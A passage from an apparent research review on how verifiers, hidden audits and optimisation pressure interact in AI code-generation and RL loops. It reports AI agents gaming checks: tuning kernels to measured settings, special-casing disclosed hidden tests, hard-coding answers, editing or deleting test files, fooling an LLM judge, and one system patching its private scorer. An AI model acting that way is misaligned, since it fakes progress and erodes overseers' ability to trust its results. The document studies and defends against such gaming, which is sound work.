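Gallego sorts the problems into four types. Speeds in the table are relative to the starting kernel.

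| Type | Cases | Example | Visible speed | Hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tuning for the measured settings | 9 | Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, the only degree that the loop measured | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| B. Errors in code that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro used a wrong constant in the arithmetic for a second number system | 36.5× | wrong answers |
| C. A special case for a disclosed hidden setting | 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch for SHAKE128, a hash function that the instructions had named as the hidden setting | 10.4× | 15.7× |
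| D. A method that suits only the visible data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on evenly spread values, but a few values dominated the hidden data | 6.87× | 1.02× |

The four type C kernels passed the hidden test, so they are not among the 16 failures. Two of the 16 failures do not belong to any type. Those two kernels were better, but the hardware was already at its limit at the hidden setting, so they could not produce a gain there. Dropping these two and adding the four type C kernels gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

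Most type A kernels lost little speed at the hidden setting. Six of the nine ran at 88% to 95% of the original speed, and one about matched it. The other two fell to 34% and 23%, so a simple count of failures doesn't show how widely they vary in severity.

Some of the tuning was deliberate. GPT-5.5 explained one shortcut by writing "since the benchmark sizes are already known". But the kernel that fell to 34% contained no branch for particular settings. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a multiplication routine to use a small table. This was faster in the visible settings, which called the routine three times per thread. The hidden setting called it 15 times, and the tables no longer fitted in the processor's fastest memory. Opus 4.7 never mentioned the hidden mode in its reasoning, and selecting on visible speed was enough to produce the drop.

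For three searches, Gallego plotted the hidden speed of each successive best kernel. Visible and hidden speeds moved together until a kernel tuned to the visible settings became the new best. After that, visible speed kept rising, but either the hidden speed fell below the starting kernel's or the answers became wrong. These are clear cases of overoptimisation, but Gallego chose them as illustrations, so they do not show how common the pattern is.

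Gallego also repeated three of the Opus 4.7 searches. In one, the kernel again failed to transfer, with almost the same loss but a different kind of tuning, so the exact shortcut evidently varies from run to run even when the gap recurs. In another, the kernel succeeded again. The third repeat found no improvement.

### Removing details of the hidden test

The type C cases arose because the instructions for three tasks mistakenly included the hidden setting. Gallego reran these tasks with all three models, once with the disclosure and once without, for 18 searches in total. With the disclosure, four of the winning kernels contained a special branch for the hidden setting. Without it, the same model did not write that branch in any of those four cases. GPT-5.5 did write one for another hidden setting, a standard hash length it could have known from public documents.

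This is good evidence that the models used the disclosed details, but the effect on hidden performance is less clear. On one task, GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel ran at 0.54 times the original speed with the disclosure and 2.17 times without it. Opus 4.7's kernel gave wrong answers with the disclosure, but without it was correct and ran at 2.29 times the original speed. With only one search per condition, any of these differences could be chance. Overall, 7 of 9 kernels passed the hidden test with the disclosure and 8 of 9 without it.

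### Choosing what to hide

Gallego first recommends checking everything the model reads for details of the hidden test. The model can still guess a hidden setting if it comes from a short public list, such as the standard values in a family of cryptographic methods, so Gallego recommends hiding something that models cannot look up or guess, such as how the input data are distributed. Unusual problem sizes also work. Two of the tuned kernels had fast paths for sizes that are powers of two, and hidden sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed them. This fits the theoretical result that drawing audit items from a large, unpredictable set weakens attacks that depend on recognising them.

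A hidden test should also measure the quantity that the loop optimises. Eight of the nine type A kernels gave correct answers at the hidden setting but ran slower than the starting kernel, so a gate that checked only correctness would have accepted them.

Rules in the prompt offered little protection. The prompt for one task told the model not to hard-code the settings. The winning kernel read the setting at run time, as instructed, but switched to a fast path if it had the expected value. A text search for such branches is easy to run and catches the explicit ones, but it would miss the slow multiplication routine and the wrong constant. Gallego also advises reporting the cause of each failure, since a failure rate alone doesn't distinguish gaming from harmless limits.

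The evidence for these rules comes from one type of chip and mostly from one search per task and model. A language model classified the failures, and Gallego reviewed its decisions. A second language model, which did not see the first one's answers, agreed on the type of failure in 15 of 21 cases and on whether any gaming had occurred in 18.

Removing details from the instructions may also fail if agents can find those details elsewhere. METR concluded in August 2026 that agents in a July incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

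### Held-out tests as detectors of gaming

A failed hidden test is evidence that a program is wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the agent cheated. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared hidden tests with other ways of detecting cheating. They gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and left the visible tests and the testing script where the agents could read and edit them. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10 per problem. Unlike the hidden tests in SpecBench, these were no harder than the visible ones.

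The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had 10 minutes per problem. The researchers flagged a program as possible cheating if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. They also flagged edits to the test files and asked language models to judge the submitted code. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests. Its counts were calculated from the published percentages and added up over the three agents. A heuristic solution handles many inputs without solving the general problem, for example by searching small cases properly and answering 0 for all large ones.

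| Classification | Passed all tests | Passed visible, failed hidden | Failed visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hard-coded answers or altered tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the test file after passing | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden tests flagged nine wrongly accepted programs. Four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, so the tests were right to flag them as faulty, but not as signs of cheating. The hidden tests missed at least three other faulty programs, all heuristic solutions that passed every test because the original test cases were poorly distributed. Tests held back at random from a weak suite have the same weaknesses as the rest.

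The hidden tests also missed three of the five cases of hard-coding or altered tests. In two of these, Claude Code had hard-coded some answers and still failed the visible tests. In the third, Gemini had edited the testing script, but its program was correct. A loop that keeps only programs that pass would not have kept an incorrect program in any of the three cases, but they matter for measuring how often agents try to cheat.

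Language-model judges detected gaming better than hidden tests did. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 classified all the Codex and Claude Code submissions correctly, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little when judges were already in use. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, and people did not fully review the programs that no detector had flagged, so all the methods may have missed some cases. Gabor and colleagues also expect judges to do worse on larger codebases.

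These judges also had the advantage that the agents were not optimising against them. If a judge decides which candidates survive in a loop, agents could learn to fool it, as one agent did with a judge on Gaia2. A judge that looks only for cheating also isn't designed to flag a program that is too slow but doesn't cheat, so it cannot replace hidden tests as a measure of true progress.

The detected edits to the test files were one altered script and five deletions, all by Gemini. The submitted program was correct in every case.

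The remaining nine problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. On the 145 sound problems, Codex did so on one, Claude Code on three and Gemini on none. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large. It suggests that rejecting correct work can encourage the hard-coding that a strict verifier is supposed to prevent, because hard-coding may then be the only way to pass.

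### Selecting agents on private scores

Hidden tests can also guide the development of the agents themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a machine learning model. It receives a public score for each attempt and returns one solution within a fixed budget. The system scores that solution on private data, then averages these scores across all tasks to grade the agent. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades of earlier versions and rewrites the research agent's code. The version with the best grade becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

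The private scores are a hidden audit for the inner loop but a verifier for the outer loop. An agent that games the public scores tends to get a poor private grade, so the outer loop favours agents whose gains carry over to private data. But repeatedly selecting on the private grade can inflate it too.

In the eight-day main run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years. Picking the highest of many noisy grades accounts for some of this rise. Even if no rewrite had made a difference, the best of about 100 grades would be around 2.5 standard errors above the average, so a standard error of 0.03 would be enough to produce the whole increase.

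Two additional complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. Six shorter searches started from the version accepted at step 47 and ended with average grades of about 0.78. The repeated runs reached similar grades, but they all used the same selection tasks.

The stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that the outer loop never used. The final agent matched or exceeded the human-built one on all four, and it did better than the agent that started the run. Three of the benchmarks cover kinds of work similar to the selection tasks. The fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was a new kind of work. Some of the largest gains came there, but Srikanth and colleagues tested only one weather task, with three runs per agent.

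More outer-loop search did not improve results on every benchmark. The step-47 version did better than the final version on the weather task and on MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions. The last two accepted rewrites raised the private grade without improving results on half of the outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues consider some unevenness natural because the grade averages over different kinds of task.

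The researchers also measured reward hacking on kernel-writing tasks, which the outer loop had not used either. As in their earlier study, agents optimised a kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers checked whether the gain survived when they inserted the kernel into a training program. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

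These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations. The overall fall is about twice its standard error if the combinations are independent, but many share kernels, so the evidence is weaker. All three agents also come from a single run of the outer loop.

Srikanth and colleagues describe the decline as a side effect, since the grade did not measure reward hacking. Selecting on private scores could still have caused it by favouring agents that write more robust code. A simpler possible cause is that one of the accepted rewrites made every code-writing prompt include a reminder that a private test would score the solution and that robust approaches were better. The experiment does not show which rewrites lowered the rate, and nobody tested whether the reminder alone would have had the same effect on the original agent.

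Another change affected the audit directly. On one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. The repair seems legitimate, but it could raise the agent's grade without making its solutions better. Because the code under selection could change how the private test scored it, keeping the test private did not fully separate it from the loop.

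## Setting strictness, audit and pressure together

The best level for any one of the three settings depends on the other two. A small model, invented for illustration, shows how they interact.

A loop holds a population of candidates. Some are correct, and the others are wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In each round the verifier accepts a wrong candidate with probability e and a correct one with probability c, and copies of the accepted candidates form the next population. Here e is the false acceptance rate, and c is one minus the false rejection rate. Each round therefore multiplies the odds, meaning the number of wrong candidates per correct one, by e/c. After t rounds,

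odds = starting odds × (e/c)ᵗ.

With starting odds of 0.4, 29% of the candidates are wrong.

| Verifier | e | c | Wrong after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.95 | 23% | 19% | 12% |
| Stricter, badly aimed | 0.70 | 0.60 | 46% | 65% | 90% |
| Stricter, well aimed | 0.50 | 0.60 | 14% | 6% | 1% |

The badly aimed verifier accepts fewer wrong candidates than the lenient one, but it rejects correct work even more often. A test suite that requires exact wording could behave like this, because a program with hard-coded outputs matches the wording and a program that actually solves the task may not. More rounds add optimiser pressure, which amplifies the verifier's effect, whether good or bad.

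The pass rates would mislead a developer. Over 20 rounds, the badly aimed verifier's pass rate rises from 63% to 69% while the share of correct candidates falls from 71% to 10%. With the lenient verifier, the pass rate rises by less than one percentage point, but the share of correct candidates grows to 88%.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same break-even point for GRPO with random verifier errors, because the learning signal scales with 1 − a − r, which equals c − e. Its equations predict slower change than the odds model does. Late in training, the share of wrong responses falls as 1/t² if the verifier never rejects correct work, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. False rejections therefore slow the end of training even when the verifier accepts correct work at a higher rate than wrong work.

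The odds model also leaves out generalisation between responses, so it cannot explain why accepted errors spread in the bandit experiments by Moya and colleagues. In those experiments, the verifier accepted every correct response and e/c could not exceed 1.

### The break-even audit rate

Suppose an audit removes a share s of the accepted errors before the loop copies them. Each round then multiplies the odds by e(1 − s)/c, and errors become rarer if

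s > 1 − c/e.

For the badly aimed verifier, the break-even share is 1 − 0.60/0.70, or 14%. An audit that examines a quarter of the accepted candidates and catches 60% of the errors among them removes 15% of all accepted errors, which is just enough. After 20 rounds, 25% of candidates are still wrong, down from 29% at the start. Auditing half of the accepted candidates would reduce that share to under 1%, while auditing a sixth would let it grow to 51%.

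So thin a margin leaves almost no room for mistakes by the audit. If the audit also removes a share f of the accepted correct work, the multiplier becomes

e(1 − s) / [c(1 − f)].

When s is 15%, errors spread again once f exceeds 0.8%. An audit of a quarter of the candidates reaches that level if it wrongly rejects just over 3% of the correct work it examines.

Extended test suites can make more mistakes than that. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward in training but failed additional tests. An early version of its classification rules counted 69% of the programs as truly wrong, and the refined rules counted 48%. Other causes of failure included faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and resource limits.

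### New errors and blind spots

The odds model keeps e, c and s fixed, but an optimiser can change all three. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted near misses. By about step 50, the verifier's false acceptance rate had risen to nearly 1, so almost every response earned the reward and learning stalled. In the odds model, if e for the lenient verifier rises from 0.90 to 1 after ten rounds, the share of wrong candidates goes from 19% back up to 28% by round 20. The loop, which needed no audit at first, now needs one that removes more than 5% of accepted errors.

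Egashira and colleagues also found that a verifier with fewer errors can do more harm. Training collapsed when the wrong answers the verifier accepted were spread unevenly around the right one. It only plateaued when they were spread symmetrically, even though that verifier had a strictly higher error rate. One possible reason is that an uneven verifier rewards the model for aiming to one side of the right answer, whereas under a symmetric one the model does best by aiming at the right answer itself. Removing some accepted errors can therefore make training worse, even if the verifier rejects no additional correct work.

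An audit with blind spots fails differently, because the errors it can't detect multiply. Suppose an audit always detects certain kinds of error, which make up 60% of errors at first, and never detects the rest. If it covers a quarter of the accepted candidates, it removes 15% of accepted errors in the first round, as before, but after 20 rounds 78% of candidates are wrong. Auditing every accepted candidate gives almost the same result. By round 20, fewer than one accepted error in a hundred is of a kind the audit can detect, so it finds very few errors.

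Selection is enough to cause this failure. If the optimiser also learns from the audit's verdicts, it can produce more of the errors the audit misses, and the audit fails sooner. A larger audit of the same type does not help, but one that checks for different errors can.

### Audit budgets in reinforcement learning

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied several properties of an audit during reinforcement learning. (This is a different group from the one behind *Wrong the Same Way*.) In their main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each LeetCode problem. A quick check accepted some programs that failed the real test suite, and the researchers used the real suite to audit some of the accepted programs. At the start, 24% of the model's responses were already incorrect programs that the quick check accepted. The researchers then trained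 the model for 40 more steps.

A program that passed the lightweight check scored 3.5, and one that compiled but failed scored 0.5. If the audit caught an error that the check had accepted, the program scored −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it.

| Programs audited | Share of accepted programs | Accepted errors in the last ten steps, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
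| None | 0% | 53% |
| Single programs at random | 33% | 46–56% |
| All passes on randomly chosen problems | 33% | 36–52% |
| All passes on the problems with fewest passes | 10% | 40–45% |
| All passes on the problems with fewest passes | 20% | 0.1–0.3% |
| All passes on the problems with fewest passes | 33% | close to 0% |

The jump between 10% and 20% resembles the threshold in the odds model. The researchers' choice of programs to audit mattered as much as the number they audited. GRPO rewards a response for doing better than the others on the same problem, so if an error is the only one of 16 responses to pass, its advantage is 3.75 standard deviations. If 12 of the 16 pass, each of those has an advantage of only 0.56. Catching an error where few responses pass therefore reverses a much stronger push towards errors.

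Auditing a random third of problems is too little for a related reason. When every pass on a problem is an error, auditing that problem exactly reverses the push towards those errors. With a one-in-three chance of an audit, the average push is 2/3 − 1/3, or a third of its original strength, so it still favours the errors. The chance of an audit would have to be one half to bring the average push to zero.

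Auditing a random quarter was enough in the language-model test by Moya and colleagues, whose correction gives each detected error more weight when the audit is smaller. Li and colleagues tested two comparable corrections in Countdown-Code. Both reduced accepted errors to low levels, but the weighting made individual updates noisier, and final accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than when the same number of audits targeted problems with few passes. The targeted audits came within about two points of a full audit with 28% as many labels.

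The result also depended on the penalty for caught errors. At each step, Li and colleagues audited the eight problems with the fewest passes. Accepted errors were at 46% when caught errors earned 0.5, the ordinary reward for failure, and at 0.04% when the reward was −2.5. If every pass on a problem is a caught error and earns 0.5, all the compiling responses get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem, while unaudited errors on other problems still earn the full reward.

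A larger penalty made up for fewer audits only temporarily. With 10% audited and a reward of −11.5 for caught errors, accepted errors fell to 2% midway through the run, then rose to 10% by the end and to 45% within ten more steps. Stopping at the midpoint would have made the smaller audit look sufficient.

Before training, Li and colleagues also calculated whether the average update would favour accepted errors. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of the result correctly predicted whether errors would persist. This included 13 of the 16 runs for which they had registered the prediction in advance. The size of the result did not reliably show which audit design would work better.

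Fewer accepted errors did not always mean more correct work. On new LeetCode problems, the targeted audits almost eliminated accepted errors but had no detectable effect on accuracy compared with random ones. In Countdown-Code, accuracy was 5.3 points higher, but in only one pair of runs. The results also depend on the stronger check being reliable.

### How precisely an audit can time a stop

A developer can also use an audit to decide when to stop. In the worked best-of-n example, the gold reward peaked at 1.25 and had fallen to about 1.16 by 60,000 draws. Suppose the developer grades n outputs at each of two checkpoints, and the grades are independent with a variance of 1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). It equals half of the 0.09 fall when

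2√(2/n) = 0.09, so n = 8/0.09², or about 990.

The developer therefore needs roughly 1,000 graded outputs per checkpoint for the fall to reach two standard errors. Even then, the measured fall would exceed that threshold only half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer needs about 2,000 outputs per checkpoint. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can reduce these numbers, and would halve them if the paired grades had a correlation of 0.5.

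With 100 graded outputs per checkpoint, the gold reward would have to drop by 0.28 for the decline to reach two standard errors. In the worked example, it drops that far only after about two million draws, whereas the best stopping point was about 1,400 draws. A small audit therefore cannot locate the peak, though it can still prevent a severe decline.

Checking repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. A single check at two standard errors has a 2.3% chance of falsely reporting a fall, but 20 independent checks have a 37% chance of doing so at least once. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer could require 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 1,950 outputs per checkpoint. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) cautions that guarantees for a fixed sample may not hold if the data determine when to stop. It recommends confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid whenever the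 auditor stops. It also reduces the labelling needed by first checking the labels most likely to change the final score.

### Ways to spend a fixed budget

In the odds model, the total change in the log odds over t rounds is

t × [log(e/c) + log(1 − s)].

More search multiplies the bracketed expression, a better verifier lowers its first term, and a larger or more accurate audit lowers its second term. Extra search makes the population worse if the expression is positive, and achieves little if it is only slightly negative.

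The table starts from the badly aimed verifier with an audit that removes 15% of accepted errors.

| Change | Wrong candidates at the end |
|---|---|
| No change, 20 rounds | 25% |
| 40 rounds instead of 20 | 22% |
| Half of accepted candidates audited instead of a quarter | 0.7% |
| Stricter verifier with e = 0.65 and c = 0.60 | 7% |
| Stricter verifier with e = 0.60 and c = 0.50 | 37% |
| Old audit items, which now catch 40% of errors instead of 60% | 51% |

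If audit labels account for nearly all the cost, doubling the number of rounds costs the same as doubling the share audited, and the larger audit is far better. With the lenient verifier, money is better spent on search, because 20 more rounds without any audit would cut the share of wrong candidates from 12% to 4%.

Making the verifier stricter helps in this model only if it cuts e by a larger proportion than c. Switching from the lenient verifier to the badly aimed one backfires because it cuts e by 22% and c by 37%. The hardening of Terminal Bench did cut e by a larger proportion than c. Even a well-aimed strict verifier may not help a short search, as the earlier example with 20 and 200 draws showed.

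Developers can also use audit labels to improve the verifier. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* compares verifiers trained with and without an audit of the proposed errors in their training data. With false rejections held at 5%, the audit raised the share of wrong solutions rejected from 84.8% to 89.6% on one test set, from 60.0% to 62.3% on another and from 82.6% to 83.2% on a third. The last gain is smaller than the variation between runs. This use of labels makes most sense if the verifier will judge many candidates, because the developer needs to collect the labels only once.

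A larger audit is most useful when the loop is near break-even or when the developer needs to detect a small decline. Which items to audit depends on the audit's purpose. To estimate quality precisely, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) recommends concentrating audits where the proxy's squared error is likely to be largest. To correct GRPO, Li and colleagues had the most success with problems that few responses passed. Labels chosen for correction are not a random sample, so their raw average may poorly estimate overall quality.

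Fresh items help when the loop has adapted to the old ones. In the table, replacing the overused audit would bring wrong candidates back from 51% to 25%. If the audit has returned only a few verdicts, reusing it causes little overstatement, because the worst case grows with √(k/N) for k bits of feedback and N items. New items of the same type cannot remove a blind spot, so a developer who suspects one should change what the audit covers.

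### Raising the weight on a verifier

Pressure also depends on how much weight the loop gives the verifier, as well as on the length of the search. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs machine learning systems and states reasons for its choices. The verifier tests the reasons. If the agent claims that a feature is important, for example, the verifier removes the feature, retrains the system and measures the loss of accuracy. The search maximises validation accuracy plus a weight times the verifier's score. Lee and colleagues define

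pressure ratio = average of (weight × verifier score) / standard deviation of validation accuracy.

In the original configuration, the ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089 on six datasets, so the verifier had little influence on the search objective. One cause was a rule that adjusted the weight according to accuracy. On a credit-scoring dataset, it cut the average weight from 0.088 to 0.030. Finding no gaming in that configuration would have been weak evidence that the verifier could resist it.

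Lee and colleagues then raised the weight until the ratio reached 63.7 on one dataset. They thought the agent might state fewer claims, because the score is an average and dropping a weak claim can raise it. The number of claims did not fall significantly on any dataset. But with the weight set to 5, the verifier's score changed which design won in 14 of 18 runs, lowering validation accuracy by an average of 3.4 points.

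When the researchers explained the scoring rule and asked for fewer claims, the agent made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six datasets. So the agent could have used this strategy, but the search had not found it. The search had made at most 38 proposals per run, and the feedback did not include the number of claims. Lee and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as evidence that the verifier is robust.

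Letting the agent consult the verifier before committing to a design may have done more damage. On the credit data, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the verifier's score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may come from special scoring rules for small designs. Held-out scores were also noisy, changing by a factor of 0.61 to 2.71 when an identical configuration was repeated. A pressure ratio can also mislead, since it can be high just because accuracy barely varies. It measures how strongly the verifier influences the objective, and a separate audit is needed to determine whether that influence is beneficial.

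### How much of a gain an outside panel confirms

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots. It distinguishes between using a score to choose among existing candidates and optimising against it. Average accuracy may be enough for choosing, but under optimisation, one rare type of error that the verifier accepts can make the score useless if the search finds it.

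They propose scoring the first and last versions of a robot's policy with the training verifier and with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. The measure is

panel gain / training verifier's gain.

A ratio of 1 means the panel's score rose as much as the training reward, and a negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training reward rose. In the invented database example from the first section, the visible score rose by 85 points and the hidden score by 45, so the ratio is 0.53. For the badly aimed verifier, the pass rate rose by 6 points while correctness fell by 61, so the ratio is about −10. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains as well, since the ratio is unstable when the training gain is small. A panel that shares the training verifier's errors would also show gains that are not real.

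They also suggest measuring the verifier's error rate on outputs from the first and last versions, labelled in the same way. In the odds model, this would show whether e had risen during training. Robotics researchers have yet to run such tests on a learned verifier under optimisation. All the accuracy figures in the survey come from candidates that had not been optimised against the verifier. Even without optimisation, one verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded and model-generated video.

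### Combinations that remain untested

The studies in this section each vary only some of the settings.

| Study | Verifier | Audit | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fixed within each task | Varied size, selection and penalty | Mostly 40 training steps |
| Moya and colleagues, language-model test | Fixed | 25%, 50% or 100% of accepted responses | 20 training rounds |
| Egashira and colleagues | Varied type and rate of error | Exact answers, used only for measurement | Tracked during training |
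| Lee and colleagues | Fixed, with or without advance access | Held-out data, used only for measurement | Varied verifier weight and search length |

None of these studies tests whether a stricter verifier reduces the amount of auditing a loop needs. The odds model predicts that it does if the verifier is well aimed, but that making a badly aimed verifier stricter increases the auditing needed. Li and colleagues' experiment could test this by repeating the 10% and 20% audits with several verifiers of different strictness.

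The two studies that use audits to correct training also assume that the audit labels are right. Neither tests what happens when the audit misses errors that the model can learn to exploit, or how long a barely sufficient audit keeps working. Errors returned late under the −11.5 penalty, which suggests that 40 steps may be too few to tell.
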